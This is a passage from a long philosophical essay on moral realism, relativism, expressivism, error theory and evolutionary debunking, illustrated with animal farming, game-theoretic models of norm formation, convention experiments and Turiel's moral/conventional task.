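Self-interest also explains some moral disagreement. Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that we should give almost all our money to famine relief, and that failing to do so is nearly as bad as murder. Anyone who accepted this would have to give up most of what they own or regard themselves as a terrible person, so it is not surprising that hardly anyone accepts it, even if it is true. Few people have this much at stake in a mathematical theorem, which helps to explain why morality is more contentious than mathematics. People also argue about scientific questions that affect their interests, as creationists do about evolution. Enoch adds that people's moral views tend to suit their interests, as when the American South defended slavery and the North condemned it.

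The defender of pig farming has an interest in thinking it acceptable, since otherwise he would have to give up pork or think badly of himself and most of his family. Self-interest explains the critic's view less well, if she liked pork too. This difference shows how the defender could have missed a moral fact, if there is one, but it doesn't show that the critic is right. A conventionalist can also accept that interests shape moral views, and add that interests shape the norms that make those views true.

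People disagree about many subjects besides morality, including philosophy. If lasting disagreement among intelligent people shows that a question has no true answer, then the question of whether this argument is sound has no true answer either, because intelligent philosophers disagree about it. Enoch thinks this makes it very hard to state an argument from disagreement that does not defeat itself. Mackie is in a better position because he relies on a particular explanation of moral disagreement, not on disagreement alone. But he holds that almost everyone is mistaken about what kind of thing morality is, so he can hardly object when realists say that many people are mistaken about what it requires.

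### Agreement under ideal reflection

Some opponents of realism argue from the moral disagreements that would remain without ignorance, bias or bad reasoning. If two people knew every relevant non-moral fact and reasoned perfectly but still disagreed, it seems odd to insist that one of them was missing something.

Nobody can run this experiment. Brandt thought his fieldwork came close, since he concluded that Hopi and white Americans differed in basic moral attitudes and not only in their other beliefs. Moral philosophers may be another example. They have thought about one another's arguments for years, yet utilitarians and Kantians still disagree about what makes an act right. Parfit was more hopeful. He thought it too early to conclude that people would never agree, since they have pursued ethics without religion for only a short time.

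Enoch asks us to imagine two careful people, Joan and John, who do the same long calculation and get different answers. Neither is tired or drunk, and we can't find a slip. We would still conclude that one of them had made a mistake, because we already believe the calculation has only one right answer. A realist can draw the same conclusion about two people who disagree about morality. Enoch concedes that someone with no prior view about realism should count a moral dispute as some evidence against it. An anti-realist could press the point further, because Joan and John can check each other's working and will usually find the slip, while two people in a moral dispute have no agreed way of checking theirs.

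Still, a question can have an answer that no method would reveal. *A 'Parallel Arguments' Response to Harman's Case for Appraiser Relativism* reconstructs Harman's case as the claim that relativism best explains disputes nobody can resolve. It then gives the example of two people who disagree about whether the population of Vancouver Island exactly a thousand years ago was odd or even. One of them is right, although the evidence is gone forever. A relativist can reply that we know what sort of fact would settle this question, while nobody can say what sort of fact would settle how much a hen matters. That difference is a reason to doubt that there is a moral fact at all, but the reason doesn't depend on disagreement, because it would remain even if everybody agreed about hens.

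Agreement would not prove realism either. If everyone who reflected carefully came to think that a hen's suffering matters as much as a person's, they might agree because the claim is true, or because human beings have similar sympathies that reflection brings out.

Disagreement may be a stronger argument against moral knowledge than against moral facts. Sarah McGrath argues that your belief is not knowledge if someone denies it and you have no more reason to think that they are mistaken than that you are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that she counts the morality of eating meat among the questions this affects. If she is right, perhaps neither critics nor defenders of pig farming know whether it is wrong, even if one side is right. But able philosophers also reject her principle, so by its own standard we may not know that it is true.

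### When relativists lose the disagreement

Relativists can easily explain why moral views differ, but they have difficulty explaining how people with different views contradict each other. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Jane says that eating meat is wrong and Eric says that it is not. On the simplest kind of relativism, Jane is reporting that she disapproves of eating meat, and Eric is reporting that he does not. Both reports can be true, so Jane and Eric are not contradicting each other. The same is true if Jane is talking about her society's moral code and Eric about his.

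This kind of relativism also makes it hard for people to agree. If Smith says that stealing is wrong and Jones replies, "That's true, stealing is wrong", Jones seems to be saying one thing twice. But on this view, the first half of the reply endorses a claim about Smith's code and the second half makes a claim about Jones's.

David Wong, who defends relativism, suggests that we overlook this because we mostly talk to people who share our values. *A 'Parallel Arguments' Response to Harman's Case for Appraiser Relativism* repeats an answer by Robert Streiffer, who points out that people argue about abortion and taxes within a single culture, and even a single family. If they share a moral code, relativism does not explain why their dispute is so hard to resolve, and if their codes differ, relativism implies that they are not contradicting each other.

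Some relativists propose instead that Jane and Eric are discussing the same claim, but that its truth depends on the standards of whoever assesses it. Anyone who assesses the dispute will then find that at most one of them is right. This restores the contradiction, but each can still be right by their own standards, and it is unclear why either should care about being wrong by someone else's.

These objections are good evidence that people do not mean "wrong by my code" when they call something wrong. But people could be assuming a universal standard that does not exist, so the objections are not evidence that there is one.

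### A hen in a cage

An example with invented numbers shows which part of a dispute these theories disagree about. Suppose the critic and the defender each score the harm of keeping a hen in a cage by multiplying the probability that the hen suffers, how intense the suffering would be from 0 to 10, and its moral weight, where 1 means that it counts as much as the same suffering in a person.

| | Probability | Intensity | Moral weight | Score |
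|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Defender | 0.4 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Defender, after accepting the critic's probability | 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

At first the critic's score is 22.5 times the defender's. If research on hens then persuades the defender that the probability is 0.9, the critic's score is still 10 times his. All of the remaining difference comes from moral weight. (If the defender chose 0.1 because he thinks that hens feel less than people do, he should have lowered the intensity instead, and research might change his mind about that too.)

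A realist thinks there is a fact about how much the hen's suffering counts, so at most one of the two weights is correct, and the correct weight might be 0.5. A conventionalist would consult their society's norms, which may be too vague to supply a number. A relativist would say that both weights can be correct if the two people have different standards. On a law-based view, the correct weight is whatever the law implies, and for Aquinas that would be zero, since he thought we owe animals nothing directly. For constructivists, the weight depends on the procedure. Rowlands's contractors, who might turn out to be hens, would choose a much higher weight than Carruthers's, who know they are human.

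Expressivists and error theorists both deny that there is a correct weight, but they disagree about what the critic and the defender are doing when they argue about it.

### Disagreement in attitude

Expressivists hold that moral statements express attitudes or plans. A. J. Ayer gave an early, simple version in 1936, when he compared "Stealing money is wrong" to saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. Charles Stevenson, writing in the 1940s, used the idea to explain moral disagreement. Two people disagree in belief if they think different things are true. They disagree in attitude if they want different things and cannot both be satisfied, like two friends planning dinner together who want to go to different restaurants. Most moral disputes involve both kinds.

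In the hen example, the difference in probability is a disagreement in belief, and the difference in moral weight is a disagreement in attitude, since the critic cares more about the hen. The dispute is still real, because the law must either allow the cage or ban it. Expressivists therefore avoid the relativist's problem without needing moral facts. They can also explain why moral arguments get so heated, and why people who happily take an expert's word about plate tectonics are reluctant to do so about abortion.

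Their own problem is that people use moral sentences without expressing any attitude. Consider this argument:

1. Gassing pigs is wrong.
2. If gassing pigs is wrong, then paying people to gas pigs is wrong.
3. So paying people to gas pigs is wrong.

The argument is valid. But the defender could accept the second premise without disapproving of gassing pigs, so "gassing pigs is wrong" cannot express disapproval there. If those words differ in meaning between the two premises, the conclusion does not follow. Philosophers call this the Frege–Geach problem.

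Simon Blackburn tried to solve it as part of quasi-realism, his programme to show that expressivists are entitled to talk as realists do. He suggested that someone who asserts the second premise expresses disapproval of a combination of attitudes, namely condemning the gassing but not payment for it. Critics answer that a person with this combination would only have an attitude that others dislike, whereas someone who accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion contradicts themselves. Expressivists have proposed many other, more elaborate solutions, but none has won general acceptance.

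Quasi-realism lets expressivists say that a society is wrong to approve of terrible things. Blackburn says that kicking dogs would be wrong whatever anyone thought about it. He treats this as a moral statement, which expresses disapproval of kicking dogs even in an imagined world where everyone approves of it, and disapproval of letting approval decide the matter. An expressivist can likewise say that a lone critic of pig farming is right and her whole society is wrong, and saying this means taking her side.

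The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a worry that this success creates. If quasi-realists will say it is a fact that gassing pigs is wrong, and even that this fact does not depend on anyone's attitudes, it is hard to see what they still disagree with realists about. Perhaps they differ in how they explain moral thought. Quasi-realists explain why people call things wrong by describing people's attitudes and what those attitudes do for them, without mentioning wrongness. If so, the dispute depends on whether such an explanation leaves anything out.

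### Error theory and giving up moral talk

Error theorists agree with realists about what people mean. When the critic calls pig farming wrong, she means to say something true that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. But error theorists hold that nothing has the property of being wrong, so what she says is not true. The defender's claim that pig farming is morally acceptable relies on the same moral standards, so if there are none, his claim is not true either.

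The first step in the argument for error theory is that moral talk commits people to something such as reasons that apply to everyone, whatever they want. The second is that no such thing exists. Realists have objected to both steps. David Lewis thought there might be no firm answer about the first. He thought that nothing fits our idea of a value perfectly, but that something may fit it well enough to be called a value if we speak loosely. If Lewis is right, the choice between error theory and a modest kind of realism is partly a choice about how to use words.

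Error theorists disagree about what to do with moral language. Fictionalists suggest that we keep using it without believing it, much as people talk about characters in novels, while abolitionists want us to stop. Ethan Moore, a doctoral student at the University of Edinburgh, defends abolition in *How to abolish morality?* (Veit 2026), a conversation with the philosopher Walter Veit. Moore points out that moral language could be useful even if it were never true, but he thinks it does social damage and gets in the way of many of our goals. This claim is about the effects of moral language, so error theorists and realists could each accept or reject it.

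Veit (2026), in *To Hell With Morality*, wants philosophers to abolish moral philosophy too. He compares it to alchemy and points out that philosophers have not reached a consensus in 2,500 years. But they have not reached a consensus on error theory either, so lack of consensus is a poor reason to prefer error theory.

Joel Marks shows what abolition might mean for animals. Marks taught ethics and believed that using animals for food was wrong, until he concluded that nothing is right or wrong. In *Confessions of an Ex-Moralist*, a 2011 *New York Times* essay, he wrote that he now simply disliked animal agriculture very much and wanted it to stop. He found that he was just as committed to ending it, and he thought he had become more persuasive, because people get defensive when someone accuses them of doing wrong but may listen to a description of what happens on farms.

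His approach relies on people caring once they know the facts. If the defender has read all about carbon dioxide stunning and does not mind it, Marks can tell him more about pigs or appeal to other things he cares about, but cannot say that the defender is making a moral mistake. A realist could say that, though the defender might ignore it. Marks's campaign and a realist's could therefore look much alike in practice, and error theory gives people who want to protect pigs no reason to stop.

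### Whether we need moral facts to explain moral beliefs

A theory of morality has to explain more than disagreement. Harman's challenge, which contrasts the burning cat with the proton, is broader because he claims that moral facts explain no observations at all. But training also affects what scientists observe, and it has sometimes led them to see things that were not there. Michael Green, in course notes on Harman (2010), therefore prefers the more careful claim that, on the whole, scientific observations are best explained by facts and moral ones by social training. Green thinks Harman has not proved this but may well be right.

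Harman's challenge makes Mackie's argument more serious. Realists sometimes point to growing agreement, such as that about slavery, as a sign that people are discovering moral facts. If one theory about upbringing and ways of life could explain both the agreement and the disagreement, realists would lose this support. But naturalists could still give Sturgeon's reply, and Enoch can grant that moral facts explain nothing we observe, because he bases his case for realism on deliberation. If Harman's claim is correct, however, nobody can support realism the way physicists support their belief in protons.

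### The Darwinian dilemma

Harman asks whether moral facts explain moral beliefs. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, asks whether the actual causes of those beliefs would have led people to the truth.

Street starts from the premise that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Almost everywhere, people think they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Creatures with the opposite values would have run off cliffs and attacked their young, and so left few descendants. Street thinks that selection acted on tendencies simpler than moral beliefs, like those that move a bird to feed its chicks or a chimpanzee to help one that has groomed it. On this view, people inherit such tendencies rather than moral beliefs as such, and the tendencies shaped the beliefs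 that people later formed. If we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, we would probably have very different views about stepchildren. Street admits that the details are speculative and makes the argument conditional on the outline being right.

Realists then have to say how this influence is related to the moral facts they believe in.

**If there is no relation**, selection pushed our values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by an extraordinary coincidence. In the same way, most of our moral beliefs would probably be false.

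A realist may answer that people can correct their values by reasoning. Street agrees that reasoning has changed people's values a great deal. But we can only test one value judgement against others. If selection distorted nearly all of them, we would be using distorted judgements to correct other distorted judgements. A person who gives up eating pork because she already believes that causing needless pain is wrong has made her views more consistent, but she has not checked them against anything outside her own values.

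**If there is a relation**, the realist must explain it. The obvious proposal is that our ancestors survived partly because they could recognize moral truths. Parfit suggested that selection might have favoured humans for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured cheetahs for their speed. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis that must compete with others. On the rival account, value judgements were useful because they linked circumstances to helpful responses, as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Parents who felt that they must protect their children had more surviving descendants, whether or not they really ought to have protected them. Street argues that this account is clearer, explains more, and is simpler because it does not need moral truths.

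In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) answers three objections to the tracking account and concludes that realists can resist the dilemma. The tracking account is most plausible if moral facts are natural facts that mattered to our ancestors. If moral truths are largely about how people can cooperate, as Sterelny and Fraser think, then groups that grasped them may well have done better. But this would give us little reason to trust our views about pigs, because early humans could cooperate successfully without knowing how much a pig's pain counts.

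### Third-factor replies

Non-naturalists cannot easily say that moral facts influenced evolution, because most of them think that moral facts cause nothing. Many have therefore looked for a third factor connected to both our moral beliefs and the moral truth. Enoch (2010) calls the result a "pre-established harmony". He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection led our ancestors to value what helped them survive, so it led them to value things that are in fact good, although the goodness of those things had no effect on them. Their beliefs would then be accurate enough for reasoning to improve on, and this accuracy would not be the coincidence that Street describes.

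The obvious objection is that Enoch begs the question. Street asks why we should trust any of our value judgements, and Enoch starts by trusting one of them, a judgement of the kind evolution would have given us whether or not it was true.

Enoch's defenders reply that everyone has to assume something. We explain why our eyes are reliable by describing light, lenses and nerves, which we learned about partly by using our eyes. If that is acceptable, using some moral beliefs to explain why moral beliefs are reliable may be acceptable too.

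But intelligent lions could give the same reply. Selection led them to favour their own cubs and kill those of their rivals. If they assume that spreading one's own line is good, they too can conclude that evolution steered them towards the truth. We and the lions each think the other is wrong, and neither explanation shows which species evolved to have true moral beliefs. So third-factor replies show that realism is consistent with evolution, and that a realist who already trusts some moral beliefs need not give them up, but they don't give someone who doubts those beliefs a reason to accept them.

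Street concludes that value depends on our attitudes. If evolution shaped our attitudes and our attitudes determine what is valuable for us, no coincidence is left to explain. One can accept the dilemma without accepting this conclusion. Sterelny and Fraser note that philosophers have variously concluded from evolutionary arguments that moral judgements are false, that they are probably false, or only that they are unjustified. Street's premises support the last of these most directly, and only for people who think that moral truth does not depend on us. They do not show that there are no objective moral facts.

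### Whether humans matter more

Most people believe that human beings matter more than animals, and evolution offers an explanation of why. Street's examples of values that selection favoured include favouring relatives and rewarding those who help us. Pigs are not close relatives and do not return favours, and our ancestors benefited from eating them. Selection would therefore not have favoured caring much about pigs, whether or not they matter as much as we do. The critic can say that this undermines the defender's moral weight of 0.1, at least if his only support for it is that it seems obvious to him.

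In *The Point of View of the Universe*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that evolution explains away our preference for ourselves and our relatives, but not Sidgwick's principle that each individual's good matters equally. They argue that creatures that lived by this principle would have spent resources on strangers and left fewer descendants, so people must have reached it by reasoning.

Guy Kahane replied in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014) that this leaves the principle with nothing to apply to, because it requires us to count everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what is good. The belief that pain is bad has an obvious evolutionary explanation, since animals that did not mind injury would have died young. If such explanations undermine beliefs, they undermine the critic's main premise as well as the defender's. Street also makes no exception for pain. Some realists answer that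 pain consists partly of the sufferer's own dislike of it, and that they never claimed its badness was independent of that dislike. This seems reasonable, and it would apply as much to a pig struggling to escape the gas as to a person. But it explains only why the pain is bad for the pig, not how much weight anyone else should give it.

The critic's sympathy has a history too. People probably respond to a squealing piglet partly because natural selection made them respond to crying babies. If the defender has to distrust his indifference because of its origin, the critic has to distrust her sympathy for the same reason.

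Debunking arguments therefore favour the critic only if she can use them selectively, which requires some moral beliefs that the arguments do not undermine. Without such beliefs, the arguments count equally against a weight of 0.1 and a weight of 1. They do the most damage to a defender who relies only on the feeling that people come first. They do much less damage to one who, like Kagan, argues that people's more complex mental lives give them a higher status, because the critic would then have to show what is wrong with that argument.

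## Models and group experiments on how norms form

Evolution may explain why people favour their children and return favours, but that alone doesn't explain how a whole society comes to share a rule. Game theorists study this with small mathematical models in which mostly self-interested people adjust to one another until they behave alike. Other researchers have observed the same process in experiments with groups of strangers. If norms can arise this way, people can come to share them without anyone designing them or perceiving a moral truth.

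### Games with more than one solution

A game, in this sense, is any situation in which each person's result depends partly on what others do. Lewis's conventions arise in coordination games, where people do best by matching one another. The table shows one driver's payoffs when two drivers meet on a road. The other driver's payoffs follow the same pattern.

| | Other keeps left | Other keeps right |
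|---|---|---|
| Keep left | 1 | 0 |
| Keep right | 0 | 1 |

If two drivers meeting on a road both keep left, neither can do better by changing alone, and the same is true if both keep right. Game theorists call such an outcome an equilibrium. Suppose many drivers each pick a side at random at first, then keep to whichever side has worked best lately. Early chance differences decide which side becomes the rule. If slightly more drivers happen to keep left, keeping left works slightly better, so more drivers switch to it, and before long they all keep left.

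The stag hunt, which comes from a story by Rousseau, adds a problem of trust. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a hare alone.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 3 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 2 | 2 |

Both hunters do best if they both hunt stag. But if a share p of the population hunts stag, a stag hunter with a random partner gets 3p on average, while a hare hunter always gets 2. Hunting stag therefore has the higher average payoff only if p is more than two thirds.

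To work out how behaviour changes over time, modellers often use replicator dynamics. The idea is that strategies that do better than average become more common and strategies that do worse become rarer. Veit (2019), in *Modeling Morality*, gives the standard equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × [u(i, x) − u(x, x)]

Here xᵢ is the share of the population using strategy i, u(i, x) is that strategy's average payoff in the current population, and u(x, x) is the average payoff across the whole population. If half the population hunts stag, stag hunters earn 1.5 and the overall average is 1.75. The share of stag hunters then changes at a rate of 0.5 × (1.5 − 1.75) = −0.125, and it keeps falling until everyone hunts hare. The equation fits both biology and culture, because a successful strategy may spread when the people who use it have more children or when others copy them.

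A model of this kind shows what would follow from certain payoffs, but archaeologists and anthropologists have to find out whether people ever faced those payoffs. Alexander Rosenberg and Stefan Linquist, whose work Veit discusses, question the popular story that humans learned to cooperate by hunting big game. They point to evidence that big-game hunting brought in less than gathering did, in which case its payoffs were not those of a stag hunt. They think shared childcare fits the stag hunt payoffs better.

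### Dividing a cake

In *Evolution of the Social Contract*, Skyrms (1996) asks how two people will divide a chocolate cake when neither has a special claim to it. Each demands a share. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both get what they asked for, and otherwise neither gets anything. In a simple version, the cake has six slices and each person can demand two, three or four.

| | Other demands 2 | Other demands 3 | Other demands 4 |
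|---|---|---|---|
| Demand 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Demand 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Demand 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

A population in which everyone demands three slices is stable. A population can also be stable when half the people are modest and demand two, and half are greedy and demand four. The modest always get two. The greedy get four when paired with the modest and nothing when paired with each other, which also averages two. Anyone who demanded three would average only 1.5, so that demand would not spread. People in this mixed population average two slices each, when they could all have had three.

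The starting mix of strategies determines which outcome a population reaches. According to *The (spatial) evolution of the equal split*, populations reach fair division about 62 percent of the time from a random starting mix. Skyrms did not think this was enough to explain why fairness is so common, and he then dropped the assumption that people meet at random.

Suppose that one encounter in five is with someone who makes the same demand, and that the rest are random. Greedy and modest people then balance when 62.5 percent are modest. Greedy people meet a modest partner half the time and average two slices. But a newcomer who demands three gets them from modest partners half the time and from others who demand three another fifth of the time, which averages 2.1. Fair demands therefore do better than the others and begin to spread. Skyrms found that a small amount of this kind of correlation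 removed the unequal outcome entirely. Such correlation is also fairly realistic, since people tend to live near those they resemble and copy their neighbours. Models in which people deal with those nearby reach fair division much more reliably than models with random encounters.

Correlation could also bring greedy people together with modest ones. Greedy people do badly with each other and well with modest partners, so they have a reason to seek modest partners out. The result also depends on how people acquire their dispositions. *Sex and the Evolution of Fair-Dealing* reports very different results when the model includes a genetic basis for them. This is a bigger problem for the view that fairness is inborn than for the view that people learn it by imitation. Alexander, in *Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice*, says that explanations of this kind appeal to robustness, which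 means that fair division should keep appearing when the modeller changes the details. So far, it has done so much more reliably in models where people interact with neighbours than in those where they interact with strangers.

Even a robust result would explain only a habit of demanding half. If one person baked the cake, or is starving, many of us would think an equal split unfair. Philip Kitcher made the more general point about Skyrms's work that explaining why people behave fairly does not necessarily explain the concepts and principles they use to judge fairness.

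### Which conventions last

*The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young, 2015) studies what happens after a convention is in place. In Young's models, people know only a sample of what others have done recently. They usually choose the best response to that sample, but sometimes they make a mistake or try something different. Most of these deviations have no lasting effect, but very occasionally enough of them coincide to shift the whole population to a new convention. In the very long run, a society spends most of its time in whichever convention is hardest to dislodge.

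In the stag hunt, hare hunting lasts longer as a convention than stag hunting, although everyone would be better off hunting stag. More than two thirds of the hunters would have to try for a stag at about the same time to dislodge hare hunting, whereas slightly more than a third going after hares would be enough to dislodge stag hunting. Young showed that in two-choice coordination games, the convention that lasts longer is the one that is safer for someone who has no idea what the other person will do, which need not be the one that is best for everyone.

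Customs can therefore last without serving people well, as Isserow argued about foot-binding. The long history of eating meat may likewise show only that the practice is hard to end.

The models also predict that norms will change little for long periods and then change quickly, and that communities with little contact will end up with different norms. Young gives retirement as an example of persistence. After American law changed in the early 1960s, people could expect about the same total benefits whether they retired at 62 or 65. Retirements still clustered at 65 until well into the 1990s, apparently because people thought of it as the normal age.

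Young deliberately uses "social norm" for everything from fine points of etiquette to strong moral duties, because in each case people are more inclined to conform when others do. This is a good reason to model them all with the same mathematics, but it also means that his theory does not explain what, if anything, makes cruelty more serious than retiring at an unusual age.

### A ban on cages

The same approach can show what influence farmed animals have over norms that affect them. Suppose that the egg farmers in some region have an informal ban on cages. A share p of them obey the ban and enforce it, perhaps by refusing to lend equipment to farmers who break it. Keeping hens in cages gains a farmer 2 and costs 5p in sanctions, so the net gain is 2 − 5p. Obeying the ban gains nothing. (The numbers are invented.)

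| Share who obey and enforce | Net gain from cages | Net gain if concern for hens is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Farmers do better without cages when 5p is greater than 2, so the ban spreads only if p is more than 0.4. If 30 percent of farmers enforce it, the others do better with cages. Some of the enforcers then give up, which weakens the sanctions and makes cages even more advantageous. If 50 percent enforce it, the process runs in reverse until no farmer uses cages.

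This calculation does not include the hens' suffering. If farmers switched to a cage that was ten times as painful but equally profitable, the threshold would still be 0.4. Suffering could matter indirectly, for instance if distressed hens laid fewer eggs. But farmers would then be responding to the lost eggs, and they would no longer have that reason to change if they found a breed that laid well while in pain.

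Now suppose that each farmer would give up 1 to avoid making hens suffer. This reduces the gain from cages to 1 and the threshold to 0.2. If each would give up more than 2, they would stop using cages without any enforcement. Shoppers could have the same effect by paying more for eggs from uncaged hens. In each case the hens affect the norm only through people who care about them.

Human victims can change the farmers' payoffs by retaliating. Suppose dust from the cages made the neighbours ill, and their retaliation cost each farmer with cages 3. Keeping cages would then lose money even if no other farmer objected.

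Leibo and colleagues object that the results of game models depend on payoffs the modeller has to choose, and that small changes in those payoffs can alter the outcome dramatically. This objection applies to the cage model, because if sanctions cost only 1.5p, the ban could never spread among farmers who did not care about hens. If enforcement took time and effort, some farmers might obey the ban but leave others to enforce it, and the sanctions could collapse. Young notes that people in laboratory experiments are willing to pay to punish others, though researchers disagree about why. The model also treats farmers' concern for hens as fixed, whereas Leibo and colleagues think norms shape what people care about. Farmers who grew up under a ban might be horrified by cages. But all of these changes to the model concern people's incentives and attitudes, so they would not give the hens any influence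 of their own.

If norms do form in roughly this way, the defender cannot cite how normal cages are as evidence that they are acceptable, and the critic cannot cite a successful ban as evidence for her view. In the model, cages remain normal below the threshold whether or not using them is a grave wrong, and above it the ban would spread even if hens felt nothing.

### Experiments with names

Arnon Levy, another critic whom Veit discusses, thinks Skyrms and Alexander have mostly explored their own models and made little use of real-world evidence. Veit replies that their models have gradually become more like real societies and can guide experiments. The best-known experiments test whether real people converge on a convention when nobody is trying to create one.

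Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, recruited people online and showed everyone in a group the same picture of a face. In each round, the software paired people up and each typed a name for the face. If the names matched, both earned 50 cents, and if not, both lost 25 cents, though nobody's balance could fall below zero. Each person then saw only what their partner had typed. Participants did not know how many others were playing, and they earned nothing for reaching agreement across the group.

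Whether a group of 24 agreed on a name depended on who met whom. In some groups, people only met the same four neighbours. These groups matched more often at first, in some cases half the time by the fourth round, but different names took hold in different parts of the network, and after 25 rounds people still failed to match at least a quarter of the time. In other groups, anyone could meet anyone. These groups matched less often at first, because people kept meeting strangers who used other names, but by round 20 to 22 everyone was using the same name. Groups of 48 gave similar results, and so did a single freely mixing group of 96.

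This experiment is good evidence that a convention can arise without a leader or a shared plan. People proposed more names than there were players, so the groups did not just settle on an obvious choice. The experiment also shows how two communities with the same needs and values can end up with different rules. Some of the variety in moral codes could have a similar cause, though these players had no reason to care which name won.

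People care about the outcome when they bargain. Young describes an experiment by Edoardo Gallo in which six buyers repeatedly divided 17 units with a seller, under the same rules as the cake game. The buyers knew that the seller was a computer program, and each could see some of the seller's recent deals with that buyer's contacts. In 11 of 13 trials, at least five of the six buyers settled on the same demand, but that demand ranged from 9 to 14 units across trials. Buyers with more contacts ended up demanding about 10 percent more on average. Theory predicts this, because people who see only a few deals are more easily discouraged by a run of bad ones. So a norm of division can be unequal, and it can favour the side with better information. However, the buyers might have been more generous to a human seller.

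*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) used the naming game to study how a convention ends. The researchers placed 194 people in ten groups of 20 to 30 and let each group agree on a name. Confederates then began typing a different name, such as "Mary", and never switched.

In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25 percent of the members and failed every time. On average, only 6 percent of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the other five, the confederates made up between 25 and 31 percent and always won over a majority, usually a large one. In one case, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success. The researchers had predicted a threshold of about 24 percent from a model in which people use whichever name they have met most often in their last 12 encounters.

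Ten groups are not many, and Centola and colleagues warn that 25 percent is not a universal figure. In their model, the threshold rises to about 40 percent if people remember their last 100 encounters. It also depends on which convention people prefer. In simulations reported in the *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), a minority of less than 10 percent is enough if people value the new convention twice as much as the old one. When people preferred the old convention, the minority had to be only slightly larger than when they had no preference. The first result resembles the cage model, where farmers who care about hens need less pressure to change.

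In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran similar games with groups of AI language models. These groups also converged on shared names, but the share of the group needed to overturn a name ranged from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the model and the name. Critics argued that these results could not be distinguished from the effects of the models' training data. The researchers defended their interpretation in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025).

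Applying the 25 percent figure to animal farming is risky. Nobody in the naming game thought it was wrong to call the face by another name, and nobody disapproved of those who did. Players lost money only because they failed to match. In Bicchieri's terms, the groups had formed a convention and not a social norm, let alone a moral rule. The players also had nothing invested in the old name, whereas a farmer may have borrowed heavily to buy cages. Someone who thinks the new rule is morally wrong might refuse to follow it however many others do. The confederates had nothing to lose by holding out, unlike a farmer who gives up cages before anyone else.

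### From stable norms to moral truth

J. McKenzie Alexander thinks we can use game models to learn about the status of morality as well as its origins. His book *The Structural Evolution of Morality* (2007), which Veit examines, applies five types of model to cooperation, trust, fairness and retribution. One game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Cheats drive out cooperators when people meet at random, but cooperators can group together and survive when people deal mainly with neighbours or can choose their partners. Alexander concludes that which rules work in a society depends on its structure.

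Alexander then argues that people have good reason to follow such rules. Nobody has the time or ability to calculate the best action in every situation, so we rely on rules of thumb, and moral rules are among the most useful. For example, a person whose neighbour's dog keeps barking does not consider poisoning it. Alexander thinks that people who follow rules like this tend to get more of what they want over a lifetime. He therefore calls morality objective, because there is a fact about which rules serve everyone's long-term interests, but relative, because that fact depends on the structure of the society. On this view, a society can be mistaken about morality if its norms serve its members badly.

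Veit thinks the models explain a good deal of moral behaviour, but he rejects this conclusion. In his view, Alexander shows at most that moral rules are useful, then treats their usefulness as a reason to think them true. How useful they are depends on what people want, and they work only for most people in most circumstances. A person powerful enough to cheat safely might do better without them. Veit adds that people who call morality objective don't usually mean that it is useful in this way. Alexander could answer that a modest kind of objectivity is the only kind available, but he would then be redefining the term, and conventionalists could accept most of what he says.

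The example of the hens makes the difference between useful and right especially clear. Alexander uses "everyone" to mean the people whose choices affect one another's payoffs. A rule permitting cages could serve the long-term interests of every farmer and shopper in a society, and on his view it would then belong to that society's objective morality. The critic would call this a reason to reject his view, but she can't use the models to show that the rule is wrong, because a payoff represents only what somebody gains or loses. A modeller could add a term for the wrongness of caging hens, but would first have to decide how large it should be, which is what the critic and the defender disagree about.

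## Experiments on whether people separate moral wrongs from broken conventions

Young's models treat etiquette and moral duty alike, but most of us would say that hitting someone and wearing the wrong clothes are different kinds of wrong. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people make this distinction, mainly by asking if an act would still be wrong without a rule against it, which is similar to Enoch's question about sex discrimination.

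### Turiel's task

The psychologist Elliot Turiel devised the standard test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains that he was arguing against Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, who thought young children see all rules as imposed by adults. According to Kohlberg, children under about six think an act is wrong because adults are likely to punish it. On this view, children first learn morality as one more set of rules and only later separate it from manners.

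In Turiel's task, a researcher tells a child a short story in which somebody breaks a rule, for example by hitting another child or by wearing pyjamas to school. The researcher then asks:

- Is it wrong?
- Would it be wrong if there were no rule against it, or if the teacher allowed it?
- Would it be wrong in another school or country, or at another time?
- Why is it wrong?

Turiel classified a child's judgement as moral if the child thought the act would be wrong anywhere, even if authorities allowed it. He classified it as conventional if the child thought permission or a change of place would make the act acceptable. He also expected children to mention harm, justice or rights when explaining moral wrongs, and custom, authority or punishment when explaining conventional ones.

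By age four, and often earlier, most children answer as Turiel predicted. They say hitting would be wrong even without a rule because it hurts, but wearing pyjamas would be fine if the teacher allowed it. Sackris's *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction* retells Turiel's conversation with a five-year-old boy who thought it would be wrong to hit people even at a school that permitted it, but that children could go naked on warm days if the rules let them. Researchers have found the same pattern with other examples, such as stealing and chewing gum in class, and among children of several nationalities and religions.

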